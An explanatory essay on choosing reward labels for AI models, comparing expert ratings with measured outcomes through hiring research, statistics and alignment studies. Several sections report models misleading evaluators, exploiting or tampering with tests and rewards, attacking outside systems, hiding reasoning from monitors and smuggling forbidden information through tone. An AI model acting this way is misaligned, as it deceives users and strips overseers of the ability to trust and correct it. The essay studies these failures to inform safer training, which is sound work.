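Training has the same effect on what a model produces, even though a model doesn't get tired or prefer leisure. If a coding model earns a reward only for passing tests, only habits from earlier training keep its code readable. A developer can weaken the reward, measure readability as well, or use test rewards only for work where passing the tests is nearly all that matters.

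Even a measure that is right on average can distort effort. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analyse a worker who knows more than the firm about when effort affects the measure. Effort a produces a real contribution with probability a and a good result on the measure with probability μ·a. The worker sees μ before deciding how hard to work, but the firm doesn't. The average of μ is 1, so the measure is unbiased. If the cost of effort is proportional to a², the best bonus, as a share of the value of a contribution, is

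bonus = 1 / (1 + variance of μ)

Suppose μ is 0.2 on half of all days and 1.8 on the other half. A worker paid by the measure works nine times as hard on the days when μ is 1.8, although effort is equally useful on both kinds of day. The variance of μ is 0.64, so the best bonus is 0.61. With that bonus, the value of the work minus the cost of effort is 61 percent of what an ideal measure would allow. A bonus of 1 would reduce this to 36 percent. A model that can tell from a prompt whether a task has a weak checker is in the same position as this worker.

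Baker and colleagues give examples of how employees responded to strong incentives. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings grew every year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs.

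Many firms therefore add supervisors' opinions to objective measures. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, pays its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on managers' assessments of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Managers can also give an objective result more or less weight after seeing how the worker achieved it.

In this theory, the weakness of opinions is that no court can verify them, so a firm may be tempted to call good work poor and keep the bonus. In the published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) show that combining the two kinds of incentive is sometimes profitable when neither is profitable alone. That result doesn't carry over directly to training a model, because it depends on the firm's need to keep its workers' trust. The argument about distorted effort does carry over, because it assumes only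 that the learner responds to the measure.

### Models that learn to convince evaluators

When the label is a judgment, a model can raise its score by doing better work or by making poor work look better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects, using two small models that are now well out of date. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, using tasks whose correct results they knew.

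They trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model based on either general chatbot preferences or people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated .59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as closely as two evaluators' verdicts did with each other (.63). By the standards used for supervisors' ratings, the reward was a good substitute for another evaluator.

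Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and could earn more by judging correctly. The table shows the changes in results after training, in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Questions, task-specific evaluations | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
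| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, worse than guessing at random between the two answers. The question-answering models selected or invented supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code and produced partly wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

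These figures are now in doubt. A re-examination published by ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. Its authors corrected one experiment and found no support for the original conclusions. They still accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

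Evidence that doesn't depend on Wen and colleagues' code also supports that claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human-style feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In its marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Liang and colleagues' experiment with an imaginary shop also found satisfied customers who would have done better to buy nothing. The 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests that flattery can spread in a real product for similar reasons, although OpenAI changed several things at once.

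### Models that exploit tests

Training on outcomes removes the evaluator, but a test still determines the reward, and a capable model can find ways to pass it without doing the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes models that write out the expected answers instead of solving the problem, interfere with the test program or look for an answer key. The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution rather than worked one out.

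Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it. In a 2025 test by METR, a model exploited the scoring in 80 percent of attempts with the original instructions, and in 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to score better on the tests they were taking.

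It is unclear whether more capable models exploit tests more often. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, though each had one company's models as an exception. A third comparison found the opposite. But the exploits have become more elaborate, and that alone makes a fixed test less reliable as a reward.

According to Rogero, a November 2025 Anthropic study found that models which learned to exploit their training tasks became much more likely to misbehave in other ways, including by deceiving people, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. In hiring, a faulty criterion leads an employer to choose the wrong person, but it doesn't normally make that person dishonest in other parts of the job.

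Anthropic reduced the spread with "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. The model then learns to exploit the task while following instructions rather than breaking them. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and that it has gaps.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a larger scale by training a large Anthropic model on 80 real training tasks they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside computer systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The model as it was before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

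When no grader was apparent and misconduct could not earn a reward, the trained model behaved well. Ordinary tests of a model's conduct can therefore miss the problem, because they may give the model nothing to gain by cheating. The researchers found no evidence that the model sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. Its misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 study, so how far such behaviour spreads probably depends on details of the training. The researchers deliberately kept flawed tasks in the training, and they present the result as what might happen to a developer who made little effort to find and remove them.

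Developers can repair the tasks and watch for cheating. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove tasks that reward misconduct, but also that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal an exploit. But if the developer also uses the monitor's verdict as a reward, the verdict becomes another label for the model to optimise against, and Rogero warns that the model may then learn to hide its reasoning and continue to cheat.

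### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should reward a model for steps a person approves of, regardless of the results. Paul Christiano proposed an early version in 2014, "approval-directed agents", which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly. The overseer does not have to specify a goal for the whole future, and can correct the agent one action at a time.

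Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, extended this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). One of their examples is an AI adviser that makes business decisions, including whom to hire. A developer could train it on later business returns, so it learns to take actions that look good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate actions that look good to a supervisor in advance, with AI tools helping the supervisor evaluate them thoroughly.

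Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process. Supervising the process works for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where results arrive too late to train on, and it gives a powerful system less reason to manipulate the measure of success. Ought also describes a compromise, in which the adviser considers actions that people might have chosen and uses predicted long-term results to decide between those that look equally good. If people approve five options, a wrong prediction can do no more harm than picking the worst of the five.

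OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on the correctness of each step was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but said it was unknown whether this would hold outside mathematics. DeepSeek later made large gains in mathematics without grading the reasoning. Good performance therefore doesn't require rewarding steps when the final answer is easy to check, and most of the case for rewarding them concerns tasks where the check is weak.

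### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to rewards later. At step i, it seeks the action that maximises

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It drops all the later rewards and adds an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

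rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The overseer may think far ahead, but must not wait to see what the action leads to.

In the first experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. The following numbers are invented to show how the incentives differ.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Ordinary total | MONA's reward for the tests |
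|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | .9 | .5 | 1.4 | .9 |
| Correct but too simple | .9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | .9 |

Ordinary training favours simple tests because they make the second step easier. MONA doesn't favour simple tests, and it favours thorough ones only if the evaluator notices that they are better.

Farquhar and colleagues found what we would expect from these incentives. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code, even though both versions received the same feedback. The setting was less realistic because the researchers had first told the model to be a "bad programmer", since it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

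In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had deliberately contaminated the outcome label, so the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing nationality. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference. As when a firm deletes the university from résumés, removing the forbidden predictor was not enough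 under ordinary training, and here the model created the substitute itself.

In a third, much simpler experiment, a program moved blocks around a grid and earned a reward for pushing one into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first block. With ordinary training, the program learned to obstruct the camera and earn the reward twice, but with MONA it pushed in one block as intended.

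The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a second, fixed model made after reading the rewritten application. The model in training learned to influence that decision through tone, and nationality again affected the result.

This puts Farquhar and colleagues at odds with Liang and colleagues, who let evaluators see simulated consequences before rating advice. Each method deals with a different failure. Hindsight makes it harder for a model to win approval with a single misleading answer, which MONA can't prevent. But if the model's earlier actions can influence the result, showing it to the evaluator gives the model a reason to manipulate it. A simulator that runs without the conversation avoids this, but a model that acts in the real world may be able to affect both the results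 and their records.

### Blind spots in approval

Training on approval can miss the best action when that action looks wrong. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because a human overseer would not have seen its value. They don't recommend the method for current systems and consider it most useful when results are hard to measure and the strategies a model might discover are hard to judge.

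An overseer can also approve of bad actions. MONA gives the model no reason to prepare a deception several steps ahead, but it still rewards actions that only look good, such as flattery. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are easier to detect, if developers make each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

Research on human judgment gives reason to doubt that evaluators will always manage this. The doctors Einhorn studied made a mistake in their overall ratings that only the patients' survival times exposed, and a method that never uses outcomes lacks that check.

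*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out a deeper version of this problem. It describes a hypothetical system with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model might represent the tampering internally, because it has to predict the altered pictures, but anyone watching the pictures would think all was well.

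Suppose the developer trains a "reporter" to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People supply the training answers for situations they can understand. At least two kinds of reporter would then give the right answers in training:

- A direct translator reports what the predictor represents as true.
- A human simulator works out what a person looking at the evidence would believe, and reports that.

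The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only where people would be wrong, and there the labels are wrong too. If evaluators answer 1,000 training questions and the camera footage misleads them on 20, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 980. More labels of the same kind increase the human simulator's lead. A better-informed evaluator would catch some of the errors, but the reporter could then learn to simulate that evaluator.

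In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center considered proposals for distinguishing a reporter that translates the predictor's state from one that simulates a person's answers. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or respond strongly to changes in the predictor's state, because a human simulator would be expected to ignore much of that state. The Center replied that a human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary as required without becoming more truthful. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the state, it remains so with this addition, so a preference for simple or fast reporters would not solve the problem either.

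This argument shows that correct answers in training don't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often real models would learn to simulate people. It also applies to outcome labels whenever the developer learns the outcome from a record that the model can alter. The camera footage in the example is meant to record results, but a reward based on it would be as high for tampering with the camera as for protecting the diamond.

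## What an outcome-based target requires: a worked choice

A developer can avoid some of these failures by deciding before training starts what counts as success and who will record it. Suppose a company runs an assistant that helps people fix computer problems, and the company wants each user's problem to still be solved 30 days later. It has 20,000 expert ratings of past answers but has followed up with few users after 30 days. It could train a reward model on the expert ratings or on the follow-up results.

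### Seven requirements

The company first has to write down its goal in enough detail that two people checking the same case would reach the same verdict. "Solved" might mean that the fault hasn't come back, the user hasn't paid for a repair and no files have disappeared. The company should also settle awkward cases in advance, such as a user who buys a new computer on day 12. Otherwise, whoever classifies these cases later can change the success rate even if the answers stay the same.

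Someone independent of the assistant and the expert raters then has to record the result. If the assistant closes its own support tickets, it can earn rewards by closing them early. An expert who rated an answer highly may be slow to accept that it failed, as managers are with people they chose to hire. A separate team could survey users on day 30 and read error logs that the assistant can't edit.

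The measure also has to cover the parts of the goal that matter. An assistant can get rid of a warning message by switching off the virus scanner, and the user may still be satisfied a month later. The follow-up therefore needs to check security settings as well as the original fault.

The company must know how long results take to become final. A case on day 12 has no label yet, and counting it as a success would favour repairs that fail on day 20. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that on social media, a change to a platform's content ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily use. If the company replaces its assistant every three weeks, each version will be gone before its first results arrive.

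It also needs a way to credit the result to the answer, since many computer problems go away without help. Suppose the company assigns users at random to an old or a new version, and after 30 days 65 percent of users with the old version and 70 percent with the new one have working computers. The new version then gets credit for 5 percentage points. Help from elsewhere can also distort a model's predictions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes a child abuse hotline where a social worker's visit may itself reduce the risk that a model is meant to predict. If the assistant passes the worst computer problems to human technicians who fix them, a model trained on the results may rate these problems as easy.

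The company has to measure a random share of the cases that would normally go unmeasured, such as drafts the assistant would not have shown and users who ignore the survey. If half of the users reply and 70 percent of those who reply report success, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35 to 85 percent. Phoning a random hundred of the users who didn't reply would narrow this range much more than sending the same survey to thousands more users.

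Finally, the company has to repeat its checks as the assistant, its users and their problems change. Campion warns that changing data can make a hiring model less valid over time. Training an assistant against a label also changes the data.

### The cost of having few labels

A sound outcome can still be a worse training label than a rating if the company has too few results. Suppose that 1,000 uncorrelated features describe each question and answer. The best prediction of the 30-day result from these features has a validity (R_e) of .60, so the features can predict 36 percent of the variance in results. They can also predict half of the variance in expert ratings, which have a matching index (G) of .80. With unlimited data, a model trained on ratings would reach a validity of G·R_e = .48, and a model trained on outcomes would reach .60.

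To see how much each model loses with limited data, put every feature and the label on a scale with a variance of 1. Let R² be the share of the label's variance that the features can predict, p the number of features and n the number of labels. Because the features are uncorrelated, the squares of the correct weights add up to R². Each estimated weight differs from the correct one by a random error with a variance of about (1 − R²)/n. The variance of the model's predictions is therefore

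R² + p(1 − R²)/n

The first term comes from the correct weights and the second from the errors in them. Only the first contributes to the correlation with what the model would have predicted after unlimited data. That correlation is the square root of the first term's share of the total:

√(R² / (R² + p(1 − R²)/n)) = 1/√(1 + (p/n)(1 − R²)/R²)

Multiplying the model's ceiling by this factor gives its expected validity. For the ratings, p/n is .05 and (1 − R²)/R² is 1, so the factor is .98 and the validity is .48 × .98 = .47. For 2,000 outcomes, p/n is .5 and (1 − R²)/R² is 1.78, so the factor is .73 and the validity is .44.

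This factor is slightly optimistic. Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, derived a stricter factor for predicting traits from large numbers of genetic markers. They estimated each marker's weight separately, so the effects of all the other markers added to the error. This replaces 1 − R² in the formula with 1. When half of a trait's variance is predictable and there are as many people as markers, their formula gives a correlation of .577, and their simulations gave .576 to .579.

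| Training labels | Validity, simple factor | Validity, stricter factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 expert ratings | .47 | .46 |
| 2,000 outcomes | .44 | .39 |
| 4,000 outcomes | .50 | .46 |
| 10,000 outcomes | .55 | .53 |
| Outcomes needed to match the ratings | 2,800 | 3,900 |

Fitting all the weights together by ordinary regression would take about 3,800 outcomes to match the ratings, so the company should plan for more than 2,800. At 100 completed follow-ups a week, collecting 2,800 would take 28 weeks, plus the 30-day wait. For a language model, p is only a rough measure of how much it still has to learn from the labels, because the model has no fixed list of 1,000 features and has already learned a great deal before it is trained on any labels.

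### What moves the crossover

The next table changes one assumption at a time and uses the simple factor.

| Change | Validity of the rating-trained model | Outcomes needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| None | .47 | 2,800 |
| 200,000 ratings instead of 20,000 | .48 | 3,100 |
| Four experts rate each answer | .48 | 3,100 |
| Experts' matching index is .90 | .53 | 6,000 |
| Experts' matching index is .70 | .41 | 1,600 |
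| Features predict only 18 percent of the variance in recorded outcomes | .47 | 7,100 |
| 100 features instead of 1,000 | .48 | 310 |

Hiring more experts hardly helps, because the 20,000 ratings already bring the model close to its ceiling of .48. This is true even if we generously assume that everything the features can't predict in a rating is independent noise. Better judgment raises the ceiling, so the company would gain more by showing its experts what happened to users they had advised, if that corrected their mistaken beliefs about which answers work.

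The row with 18 percent describes random mistakes in recording outcomes, such as users who misremember. These mistakes raise the number of outcomes needed but leave the ceiling at .60. But if the survey misses so much of the goal that its own matching index is below .78, the outcome-trained model can't do as well as the ratings, no matter how many surveys the company sends.

### Audit samples

A company doesn't know the matching index of its ratings in advance, but it can find out how good the ratings are with an audit sample, a small random set of cases for which it measures the costly, trusted outcome. It keeps these cases out of training, runs each model on them, and correlates the predictions with the measured outcomes.

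With 400 audited conversations, the ratings-trained model's validity of .47 has a standard error of about .04, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from .39 to .55. The difference between two models can be estimated more precisely, because both predict the same cases and some chance errors cancel. If a second model trained on 10,000 outcomes has a validity of .55, the interval for the difference runs from about .02 to .15. A model trained on 4,000 outcomes would be only .03 better than the one trained on ratings, and confirming that would take about 2,000 audited conversations.

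The company should audit the trained model's predictions as well as the ratings. In this example, a single expert's rating would correlate only about .34 with the result, assuming the unpredictable part of the rating is unrelated to the result. The predictions of the model trained on those ratings correlate .47 with it. A company that looked only at the .34 would underestimate how useful its ratings are as training data.

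Testing many models on an audit sample also tends to make the winner look better than it is. Arbuzov points out that when several candidates are equally good, the highest scorer is the one with the most favourable error. If the company tested five equally good models on separate samples of 400, the winner would seem about .045 better than it is. A fresh audit of the winner removes this exaggeration.

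The audit can also check a model's average prediction, which correlations don't measure. Suppose the reward model predicts that a new version of the assistant solves 70 percent of problems, but an audit of 400 users finds that it solves 62 percent. The standard error of the audited rate is about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The reward model overrates the new version, perhaps because that version writes more persuasively.

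Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this check into a routine for comparing AI systems. A cheap language model scores every answer, and a trusted, more expensive judge scores a small share of them. The method fits a curve that predicts the judge's scores from the model's, with an optional adjustment for features such as answer length. For each new system or period, it then tests whether the average difference between the judge's scores and the predicted scores is zero. If it isn't, the developer has to refit the curve or not report an absolute score for that system.

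Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 user prompts and five versions of an assistant. With trusted scores for 5 percent of the answers, the method ranked 99 percent of pairs of versions correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of using the trusted judge for every answer. The test also flagged a deliberately unhelpful version whose trusted scores averaged .31 below the prediction. The 95 percent confidence intervals they calculated from the cheap scores alone missed the true value in all 50 attempts.

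Their trusted judge was GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a few expensive judgments can correct many cheap ones, but not that either kind predicts what happens to users. They also found that reweighting old answers to estimate how a new version would do was close to guessing, because the old version rarely wrote answers like the new one's. The company should therefore generate answers from the new version and audit some of them.

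### Correcting ratings with outcomes

The company can use both labels. With 2,800 outcomes, the two models are equally valid but make different errors. The rating-trained model repeats the experts' mistakes, while the outcome-trained model has imprecise weights. If the company puts the two models' predictions on the same scale and averages them, validity rises from .47 to .52. A model trained on outcomes alone would need about 5,500 of them to reach .52.

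A more targeted method is to use the outcomes only to learn where the ratings are wrong. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) develops a two-step version for when substitute labels are plentiful and true ones are scarce. It first trains a model on the substitute labels, then uses the true outcomes to estimate a correction. This works well when the substitute's bias depends on only a few features. In that case, the paper proves that the method can match common alternatives, such as averaging models or giving true outcomes extra weight, with exponentially fewer true outcomes relative to the number of features.

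Suppose the experts' systematic errors all come from 20 features, such as length, jargon and confident tone, and the company knows which ones. It can fit a model with 21 predictors: the rating-trained model's score and those 20 features. With 1,000 outcomes, this model reaches a validity of about .57, compared with .36 for a new model trained on the same outcomes with all 1,000 features. But if the experts' errors are spread thinly over all the features, correcting them requires learning as many weights as training a new model does, and simple averaging is safer.

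De-Arteaga and colleagues use expert decisions to fill gaps in a recorded outcome. In their hotline data, the recorded outcome was whether a court or agency later removed the child from home. Many children at risk need help other than removal, so this outcome leaves out much of what the call workers are trying to judge. Their method trains a model on the workers' decisions where those appear consistent and on the recorded outcome elsewhere.

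Only one worker had assessed each case, so De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't measure agreement between workers directly. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and then estimated how much each worker's past decisions had influenced each prediction. If a prediction was confident and rested on many workers' decisions, they treated the workers as consistent. They found that this approach significantly improved precision on the high-risk cases that the recorded outcome missed.

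Experts might consistently reject answers from the computer assistant that tell users to delete their backups. Deleting a backup does no visible harm within 30 days unless something else goes wrong, so the outcome label would probably miss the danger. If the company never shows such answers, it has no outcomes for them, and expert judgment is the only label available. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may be consistent because they share a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. The company would therefore need a separate reason to believe its experts. In this case it has one, because it knows that users need backups to recover lost data.

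### Early signals for late outcomes

The company may also want to act before day 30. It can do this with a surrogate index, which predicts a late result from early signals. The company fits a model on old conversations for which it has both, using three signals from the first three days to predict the 30-day result: whether the fault returned, whether the user asked the same question again, and whether the user reversed the change. It can then label new conversations with the predicted result after three days.

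According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the standard method for comparing two versions depends on three assumptions:

- Users who receive each version are alike, apart from differences the company has recorded.
- The choice of version affects the late result only through the early signals.
- The same early signals lead to the same late results in the old and new data.

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption, but an assistant that learns to produce quick fixes can violate the other two. Suppose that, in the old data, 80 percent of problems that seemed solved on day 3 were still solved on day 30, compared with 20 percent of the rest. With the old version, half of all problems seemed solved on day 3, so its 30-day rate was 50 percent. With a new version, 60 percent seem solved on day 3, and the surrogate index predicts a 30-day rate of 56 percent. But half of the new version's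 early successes are temporary patches, and only 30 percent of those last. The true rate is .30 × .80 + .30 × .30 + .40 × .20 = 41 percent, so the index predicts an improvement when the new version is worse.

A hidden common cause can also distort the index. Skilled users may be more likely to get a repair working on day 3 and to keep their computers working until day 30. Part of the link then comes from skill, so a version that improves day 3 results will improve day 30 results less than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can make an index overestimate long-term effects, and that a change can even raise early engagement while reducing the number of users who stay.

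Most of the specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that late results rarely reverse early ones, and that published reports exaggerate how often this happens because reversals make more interesting reading. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that faster testing is worth more than the added reliability of measuring late results directly. But agreement can look high if most experiments lead to no change at either date, and two months is still fairly early.

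The reversals that specialists do report often involve content quality, which is what developers of AI assistants are trying to improve. Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking it showed to a random group of users. Those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. These figures measure whether people kept using the service, not whether it did them any good.

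Raw early results can also be poor labels. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. Rules trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the firm's existing practice. The surrogate index was a better measure. From the second month on, its estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

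The specialists nevertheless found that an early version of the final measure is often hard to beat, at least for deciding whether to launch a change. For the assistant, that early version would be whether the problem is solved on day 3. The specialists preferred simple indices, because staff want to know why a score moved. They also preferred to use experiments to learn how early results relate to late ones, but few companies have run enough long experiments to do so. The computer company can start by following a random share of each version's users to day 30 and comparing the results with the index's predictions.

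### Separate criteria

The 30-day result, security, lost files and the user's time are different parts of the goal. The company could combine them into one score, but it should record each separately first. Suppose version A solves 60 percent of problems and loses files in 1 percent of cases, while version B solves 66 percent and loses files in 3 percent. If one loss cancels out two solved problems, A scores 58 and B scores 60. If one loss cancels out five, A scores 55 and B scores 51.

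Which version is better depends on a value judgment that outcome data cannot supply. If the company records solved problems and lost files separately, it can change their weights without collecting new labels. It can also set a maximum rate of lost files and choose the version that solves the most problems within that limit. A fall in the combined score could have several causes, and separate records help the company narrow them down in an audit, for example by showing that more files were lost.

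Training with a single reward eventually requires a rule for combining the criteria. The company can still test the trained assistant on each criterion, including any that the reward leaves out.

### Standards from personnel selection

Employers have had to justify their tests under formal standards for decades. Campion identifies the main authorities in the United States as the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, issued in 1978, and SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. In January 2023, SIOP added recommendations for AI-based hiring assessments.

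The most basic requirements are that a test relates to the job and gives reliable scores. An employer can show that a test relates to the job by correlating its scores with a measure of performance, or by comparing what it measures with what the job requires. An AI developer could publish the same kinds of evidence for a reward model by reporting how well its scores correlate with audited outcomes and listing which parts of the goal it does and doesn't cover. To check reliability, the developer could compare the model's scores for the same answers on different occasions and in equivalent wordings.

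Employers also compare pass rates between groups, since a large difference may create legal liability. The computer company could check whether its reward model predicts the 30-day result equally well for novices and experts, or for people writing in their first language and people writing in a second. SIOP tells researchers to rule out other explanations for a correlation between a test and its criterion. For the assistant, this includes hiding the reward model's score from whoever judges the 30-day result.

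These standards are weaker on how to measure performance. Campion lists supervisors' ratings as an acceptable measure, alongside productivity and turnover, so an employer can meet the requirement for statistical evidence by showing that a test predicts supervisors' opinions. An AI developer who copied this practice could validate a reward model against more ratings from the same experts. The developer would also need to check more often than an employer, because a hiring test can stay the same for years while an assistant may change every few weeks.
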